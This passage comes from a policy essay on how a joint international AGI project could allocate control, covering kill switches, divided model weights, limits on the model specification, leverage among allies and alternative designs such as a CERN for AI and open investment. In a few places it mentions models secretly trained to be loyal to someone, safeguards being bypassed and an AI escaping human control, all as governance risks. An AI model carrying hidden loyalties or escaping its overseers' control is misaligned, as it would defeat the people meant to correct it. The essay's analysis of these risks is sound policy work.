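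The United States also claims growing authority over advanced chips after they leave the country. Since 19 November 2026, it has required some foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries to obtain American licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). This rule wouldn't stop the founding members from using their own half. But the department had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A future administration could extend its authority further, to the project's partners.

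Kill switches would deter the United States from seizing the data centres after creating AGI, but partners who used them would also lose the project's AI. Their threat to use the switches is credible while they can manage without the AI, but much less credible once their hospitals, power grids and armed forces depend on it.

The number of leaders needed to trigger a shutdown would matter a great deal. If any one of nine leaders could do it, and each had an independent 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for gain, the project would have about a 9% chance of a needless shutdown every year. If three had to agree, the chance would fall below 0.01%, though the real risk would be higher because one false alarm could mislead several leaders at once. Under the three-leader rule, the United States would still have to win over six of the eight other founders to be safe from a shutdown.

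Anthropic's response to the June order showed that a cooperative operator can switch off a model within hours. A government that controlled the building could disconnect the switch or copy the model to machines without one. A stronger design would make the chips stop unless the partners kept renewing their permission, so cutting the connection would also stop them. But American companies design most of these chips and might build in a way to bypass this. Apparently nobody has publicly demonstrated a switch that a determined host government could not get around.

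Encrypting the model weights and dividing the key among members would prevent any member from taking a stored copy and running it alone. The mathematics is well established, and the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in 1979. If any two of three holders must agree, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and reveal the key, while one point leaves every possible key equally likely. If six of nine founders must agree, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

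Under this rule, the United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, but six of the other eight founders could unlock them without it. The United States would probably demand that its own share always be required, which would give it a veto over every use of the model.

Dividing the weights protects them only in storage. The machines must decrypt them to run the model, and with half the machines in the United States, the American government could try to extract a copy. Training poses the same problem because it creates the weights. The safeguard would therefore depend on chips that could hide the weights from the government hosting the machines, and nobody appears to have shown that this is feasible at this scale. Dividing the weights would also become less useful as the American contractor's staff learned how to train such a model again on other machines.

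Limits on the model specification would protect the partners if an American president ordered the project's AI to act against them. If the AI refused orders that served one country or person against the others, seizing the data centres would achieve much less. Unlike the other safeguards, this one could keep working after the United States had become far stronger, because that strength would come from an AI that would not help it break the treaty.

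It would fail if Washington obtained the weights and retrained the model, or if the developer had secretly trained the model to be loyal to someone, which testers can't yet rule out. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and a government that held the weights could do far more to bypass them than an ordinary user.

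All four safeguards depend on keeping the United States from obtaining a copy of the model that it can alter and run. In its work on Intelsat, Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments once one member had a decisive strategic advantage.

### What the allies could offer or withhold

In Forethought's proposal, MacAskill explains why the United States might join and how its allies could pressure it. The table lists each of his arguments with the developments that would probably weaken it.

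| Source of leverage | Attraction for the United States | What allies could threaten | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | First place in the queue for scarce chips, and help in expanding production | To stop supplies, or supply China instead | A full American chip industry, or enough chips to build AGI |
| Researchers | Foreign talent, and American scientists who might distrust a purely national project | To ban their citizens from American AI projects | AI systems that do the research themselves |
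| Money | Shared costs | To refuse to pay | A project that earns enough to finance itself |
| Markets | Customers for AI products | To close their markets to American AI | An American economy that grows fast without exports |
| A rival project | One less competitor | To build an "Airbus for AGI", or buy chips and reserve them for an international project | An American lead too large to close |

He also mentions cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war, which would be extremely dangerous for the allies as well.

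Chips seem to give the other founders their strongest leverage over the United States today. They could not stop TSMC from supplying finished chips themselves, because Taiwan would not be a founder. They could withhold new chipmaking machines, parts and servicing, but this would take longer to work. The United States could also retaliate, since the chip industry relies on American designs and equipment too.

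Withholding supplies limits the growth of a country's computing power but does not remove the chips it already has. If American computing power would otherwise double every year, a complete cut-off would leave the United States with half as much as it would have had after one year, and a quarter as much after two. That shortfall could decide a slow race. But if the existing chips were enough for AI systems to improve their own algorithms quickly, the intelligence explosion could continue without new ones.

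Chinese developers face a comparable loss. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the developer Moonshot, who said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. This is one anonymous estimate, but it suggests that cutting off hardware would delay a capable developer without stopping it.

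Allies could preserve some of their leverage by delivering equipment in instalments. They would make each delivery only after Washington had taken a particular step, such as passing the exemption for foreign staff or opening the talks on the definitive arrangement. The United States could still stockpile chips, so the allies would have to monitor how many it had. They would also have to schedule the most valuable deliveries for after the talks, although American planners would want them before.

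The allies would have more influence if they formed a bloc before negotiating. Otherwise, Washington could weaken the group by offering generous terms to whichever country was easiest to satisfy. For example, if only one country banned its researchers from working in American laboratories, scientists from other countries could replace them. European governments avoided a similar problem in the Intelsat talks by negotiating together. The bloc would need to form early, because the first treaty would allocate the votes while the allies still controlled supplies that Washington needed. But the bloc could also demand too much. MacAskill thinks that a joint project is politically feasible only if Americans see it as serving their interests.

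The June cut-off may have made a bloc more likely. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Politicians as different as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for European AI sovereignty, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The EU was also considering measures to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. If Europe developed strong AI of its own, its leverage could grow over time instead of fading.

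### Reassuring countries outside the project

The draft treaty does not clearly guarantee countries in good standing a vote, and they would have no kill switch and no share of the weights. They would depend on the project's promises even more than the smaller founders do. The treaty offers them a share of the profits, the right to buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that lost their good standing would lose these benefits and could not take part in any AI-related trade.

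The reserved 10% of equity would benefit small countries most per person. If the project paid out $1 trillion in profit and all 184 UN members outside the founding group were in good standing, they would receive $100 billion, half divided equally and half by population. Each country would get about $272 million plus $6.80 per inhabitant, or about $27,000 per person in Tuvalu, $12 in Kenya and $7 in China. China would receive about $10 billion, or 1% of the profit, which seems a weak reason to give up its own frontier training. Access to the models and to trade might be worth much more.

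The project could withdraw most of these benefits by declaring that a country was no longer in good standing. The project's promise to respect sovereignty has Fearon's problem, because outsiders would need the promise most when the project was strong enough to ignore it. A formal say in the project would help outsiders hold it to that promise, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much say. The remaining option is to give outsiders things the project cannot easily take back, such as money paid early, computing hardware on their own territory and defensive technology. Each would also help a hostile government compete with the project.

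Like the declining states in Fearon's account, outsiders who do not believe the promises may act before the project becomes too strong. Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government would make them more likely to steal model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centres. Sabotage could make the project less safe, because its members might respond by moving faster.

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Lin notes that Moonshot has denied that its latest model improved in this way. Dividing the weights would not prevent distillation, because the copier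 needs only the model's answers. The draft treaty would sell those answers to every country in good standing, so the project would have to restrict and monitor the access it offers as a reward for restraint.

Countries that distrusted an American-led project might turn to China, which has gained users worldwide by publishing its models' weights. But China may also become a less dependable supplier. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry immediately began requiring companies to register such exports, although the proposal was still open for comment.

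Miotti would avoid the shift in power altogether by prohibiting superintelligence everywhere. A ban would have its own commitment problem, because a state that cheated successfully could gain an overwhelming lead. He argues that other states could detect cheating, since advanced AI needs chips from very few suppliers and data centres large enough to see from space. They could then respond with sanctions, export controls or shared intelligence. But he warns that within a few years superintelligence might need so little hardware that nobody could monitor it.

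## How other designs for shared AI projects allocate control

Smaller members would find it hard to hold a dominant member to its promises. Some other designs for sharing AI avoid part of that problem by leaving out the United States, and others by leaving companies in control of AI. The table compares five of these designs: two existing organisations and three proposals.

| Design | Who votes | On what basis | Who runs the work | Are the rules provisional? |
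|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (proposal) | European governments and a few partners | Partly by investment | An executive director | No, but agreed events would trigger changes |
| EuroHPC Joint Undertaking | The EU and participating states | Half for the EU, half for the states | An executive director | It has an end date |
| Open Global Investment (proposal) | Shareholders, under government regulation | Shares, with different votes per class | Company managers | Meant for the years before superintelligence, with no end date |
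| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member states in a council | No weights reported | A secretariat, with China managing at first | Its governance is unfinished |
| Standard-setting body (proposal) | National authorities, if it follows the financial model | Consensus, on the same model | Existing developers | Members can revise each standard |

### A CERN for AI

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a European institution for AI modelled on CERN. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a blueprint for such an institution. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada, or 33 states if all of them join. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion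 for data centres.

The institution would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI and might reach the frontier only later. It would have no monopoly, so losing a vote on its board would harm a member much less than in MacAskill's project.

Each state would nominate one political representative to a Member Representative Board, and a supermajority would have to approve each nominee. A state's votes would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The blueprint doesn't specify the weights or the threshold. If the founders divided half of the votes equally and half by investment, a state that paid a fifth of the cost would have about 11.5% of the votes, roughly seven times the 1.6% held by a state that paid a thousandth.

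Strategic decisions, including rules for admitting new members, could require a supermajority of the founders as well as of all full members. The two groups would be identical at first, so the separate founders' vote would matter only once others had joined. It would then protect the founders in much the same way as the condition that appears in MacAskill's summary but not in his treaty text.

Under the Centre for Future Generations' proposal, an executive director would run the institution and could hire and dismiss the other four directors. Governments would appoint the executive director, receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily decisions. The Centre takes this division of control from the European Space Agency, and warns that governments with influence over research funding might favour their own industries. Companies could invest but would only advise on governance.

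However, governments would approve significant decisions to scale up or release a model after a board of independent experts proposes them. MacAskill's draft does not list training runs among its major decisions, so the European design gives members more control on this point. The extent of that control would depend on which decisions count as significant.

Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would have to meet conditions that might include democracy and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. The board could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to technology or expel it for a serious breach.

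The governance chapter proposes a Responsible Governance Plan instead of a provisional phase. The plan would list events that trigger changes to the institution's own rules, and specify the changes in advance. If a model acquired extreme military uses, for example, the plan might require security clearances and more centralised control. Members would agree to these changes before anyone was under pressure, which is an advantage over simply requiring them to renegotiate. But they would have to foresee the right events, and the chapter does not specify who would decide whether one had occurred.

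The blueprint is also inconsistent about who approves the plan. In one passage the plan needs the consent of both the governments and the executive director, and in another the governments give final approval. Under the first version, a director could veto new limits on the director's own power.

Petropoulos and colleagues would establish the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can create under its own treaty, because a new intergovernmental organisation would take too long to set up. The EU's member states adopt and amend the regulation that governs such a body, so the three partners outside the European Economic Area (Britain, Switzerland and Canada) could vote on the institution's board but not on the regulation.

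### What EuroHPC shows

The closest working example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, including machines for AI. It began operating ten months after the proposal to create it. Countries outside the EU can join through the EU's research programmes, as Britain has.

The regulation that refounded EuroHPC in 2021 gave the EU half of the votes, as a single block, and split the other half among the participating states. Petropoulos and colleagues list EuroHPC among the European bodies that weight votes by contribution for some decisions. The EU's share is two percentage points below the 52% that MacAskill's draft gives the United States. With half the votes, the EU can block any decision that needs a majority but cannot pass one without the support of some states. If the United States accepted 50%, it would keep its veto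 but lose the power to decide ordinary matters alone.

EuroHPC is also due to expire at the end of 2033. The EU replaced its first regulation, from 2018, five years before it was due to end in late 2026. Renewal was probably easier than it would be for an AI project, since the EU did not have to give up a majority and its members wanted more supercomputers.

EuroHPC's record on staffing is less encouraging. The EU's auditors, quoted in the blueprint, reported that it had recruited only 21 additional people and had 36 in total. EuroHPC blamed its small administration and the scarcity of specialists. An institution that had to compete with AI companies for researchers would find recruiting even harder.

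Early in 2025, the Centre for Future Generations argued that the EU's existing programmes fell well short of a CERN for AI. Its main example was the AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics computing power through EuroHPC. The EU capped investment in computing at €400 million per factory, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. The Centre also objected that the programme lacked a targeted research strategy and governance designed for increasingly autonomous AI.

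Shortly afterwards, the Commission announced plans for much larger "gigafactories". These would address the complaint about scale but not the one about governance, because more computing power does not by itself create a board that decides what a model may do. In November 2026, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, in the Italian newspaper La Verità, still described Europe as lacking its own chips, infrastructure and models. This is overstated, because the French company Mistral builds models, but Europe does depend on American suppliers for the most capable ones.

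### Shares instead of seats

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, that people and governments around the world buy their shares, and that the host country regulate them. A government that cannot get a board seat might still buy part of a company. Bostrom thinks the industry already works roughly this way, but he would open ownership further and make it harder for a government to seize the companies.

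Shares could come in classes with different numbers of votes. In his illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000, and all three earn the same profit. Anyone could buy Class A. Citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could also buy the other two classes, and Class C might go to key parties as founders' shares.

To see what this does to control, suppose that 90% of a company's shares are Class A, 9.9% are Class B and 0.1% are Class C:

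| Class | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 31.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 34.3% |
| C | 0.1% | 34.6% |

The owners of 0.1% of the company would have more than a third of the votes, enough to block any decision that needed two thirds. Bostrom suggests capping any one country's holding, perhaps at 20%. If China bought that much in Class A shares alone, it would receive 20% of the profits and 6.9% of the votes. He says votes as well as profits should ideally be widely distributed, but the share structure doesn't ensure this. Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public while a few people keep control.

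The host government could forbid the company to release a product or develop a more capable model, and it could vet the staff. In return it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Other governments could regulate products sold in their own countries. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their territory, or use a shared mechanism that stops the machines unless enough countries keep sending permission.

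These promises would require a lot of Washington. The US committee on foreign investment can already block a foreign stake in an American company or restrict the stake's voting rights. Owning shares also does not guarantee access to a company's products. Under the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have kept their stake but lost the use of the company's best products. Bostrom expects that a host government might restrict sales in this way, and concedes that rivals such as China might therefore continue with their own projects. He argues that they would have even more reason to do so if the American project were national or closely held.

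He also claims that open investment is fairer than nationalisation. His measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 if one person holds everything. He estimates it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If Americans controlled a project equally and everyone else had no control, it would be 0.96.

This argument against a national project is weak against a joint one. If the people of MacAskill's nine founding countries had equal influence over a project, the same calculation would give about 0.91. Both figures leave out share classes and the draft treaty's unequal votes, each of which would make control more concentrated.

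### Speed, and the danger of a company that takes over

Bostrom's main argument for his model is that it could begin at once. A joint project needs a treaty, public money and an untested organisation, and the AI companies would probably resist it. The companies already exist, courts know how to enforce shareholders' rights, and private investors and pension funds could provide the money. Governments could add a treaty later if one became feasible. If AGI were only a few years away, a less ambitious arrangement that was already working might be worth more than a better one still under negotiation.

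That argument is strong for the weakest version of the model, which differs little from current practice. The full version would also need new laws and perhaps treaties, to admit investors from rival countries and to bind the host government. International bodies also don't always take decades to set up. Intelsat's founders needed two years and EuroHPC ten months, though EuroHPC could rely on existing EU law.

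A more troubling objection is that the model does too little about a company or AI system that seizes power. Forethought expects that a company's home government could take it over, but Bostrom would deliberately make that slow and expensive through legal protections, data centres abroad and rich shareholders who would lose money. The same barriers would hinder a government that had good reason to intervene. If an AI escaped human control, the owners' votes would not matter, because the AI would not obey the managers they had elected.

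In partial reply, Bostrom argues that a strong company and a strong government could check each other, whereas a national project would put both kinds of power in the same hands. The government could still halt development until the company met safety standards, and foreign governments could use their control over the data centres to stop a rogue company as well as a greedy host country. He accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials placed inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. These measures would help only if the overseers understood what the AI was doing and acted before the company could ignore them.

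Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Several could restrain one another, but a single protected company would find it easier to pause.

He intends the model for the period before superintelligence, after which people could redesign governance with the help of AI advisers. The reasoning resembles that behind an interim treaty, but his model has no deadline, convenor or duty to negotiate. Replacing it might also be harder, because shareholders would own their votes, and years under the model would have strengthened their property rights and given influential people a reason to defend them. A treaty could fix this by converting the high-voting shares into ordinary ones on a set date. Investors would know that date before buying and could pay less for the shares.

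### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, also has no joint ownership. Its members promise to cooperate on AI but are not developing a frontier system together. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and it had 38 founding members by November, according to La Verità. None of the original signatories belonged to the G7 or the EU (The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*).

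The WAICO agreement sets up a Council, which makes decisions and may admit observers and create working groups, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes both bodies in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, but gives no voting rule for the Council and no provisional terms. Any state can join WAICO, whereas the founders in MacAskill's proposal would choose their partners.

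The organisation had started but was still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC described it. China was the first to ratify the agreement, and a foreign ministry spokesman said China would manage operations in the meantime, according to La Verità. An initial manager can gain influence that the voting rules don't reflect, as COMSAT did at Intelsat. Members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

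If all 38 members had equal votes, China would have 2.6% of them. It could probably accept that more easily than the United States could accept 11% of a board that controlled AGI, because the Council would not control China's models. Most members have limited technology and want training, equipment and access, which China can supply or withhold outside the Council. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. A small state can use its vote in the Council to influence the programme of cooperation, but not how a Chinese developer designs its AI or whom that AI obeys.

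### Standards without joint ownership

In December 2026, Robert Trager proposed a standard-setting body modeled on those in global finance. Of these designs, it is the furthest from a joint project, because governments would not have to merge their laboratories, divide profits or agree on who owns the model weights.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is an example of how such a board can work. Its members, which are central banks and bank supervisors, agree by consensus on how much capital banks should hold against losses. Their standards have no legal force until each member puts them into its own rules. Voting weights hardly matter, because no member can impose a standard on another. The members have revised their main accord twice since 1988, so they never needed an interim treaty with a date for its replacement.

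An AI body on this pattern could set common tests for dangerous abilities, or conditions that developers must meet before training a more capable model. National regulators would enforce them on developers. The United States would give up much less than under MacAskill's draft, and China would not have to buy a minority share in an American project.

The drawback is that a government can delay a standard or weaken it at home. The Basel Committee completed its latest major package in 2017 for use from 2022, and the EU applied most of it only in 2025. Banking could tolerate that delay. If AI began to improve itself within months, a rule that took seven years to apply to developers would be useless. Supervisors could move faster if they agreed in advance to adopt emergency standards at once, but that would give the board some of the binding power that makes a treaty hard to obtain.

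Bostrom has similar doubts about international agencies, which he thinks could take years or decades to develop and would struggle with enforcement, speed and technical competence. He still considers open investment compatible with international standards, and the two could supplement each other. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits, and the standards would apply to companies in which they held no shares.

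Neither would give outside governments a dependable vote on the model specification. A standard could require developers to prove that their AI has no secret loyalty to a company or a president. If a developer refused and its own government protected it, the other members could respond only with sanctions and supply cut-offs, which they could have used without a board.
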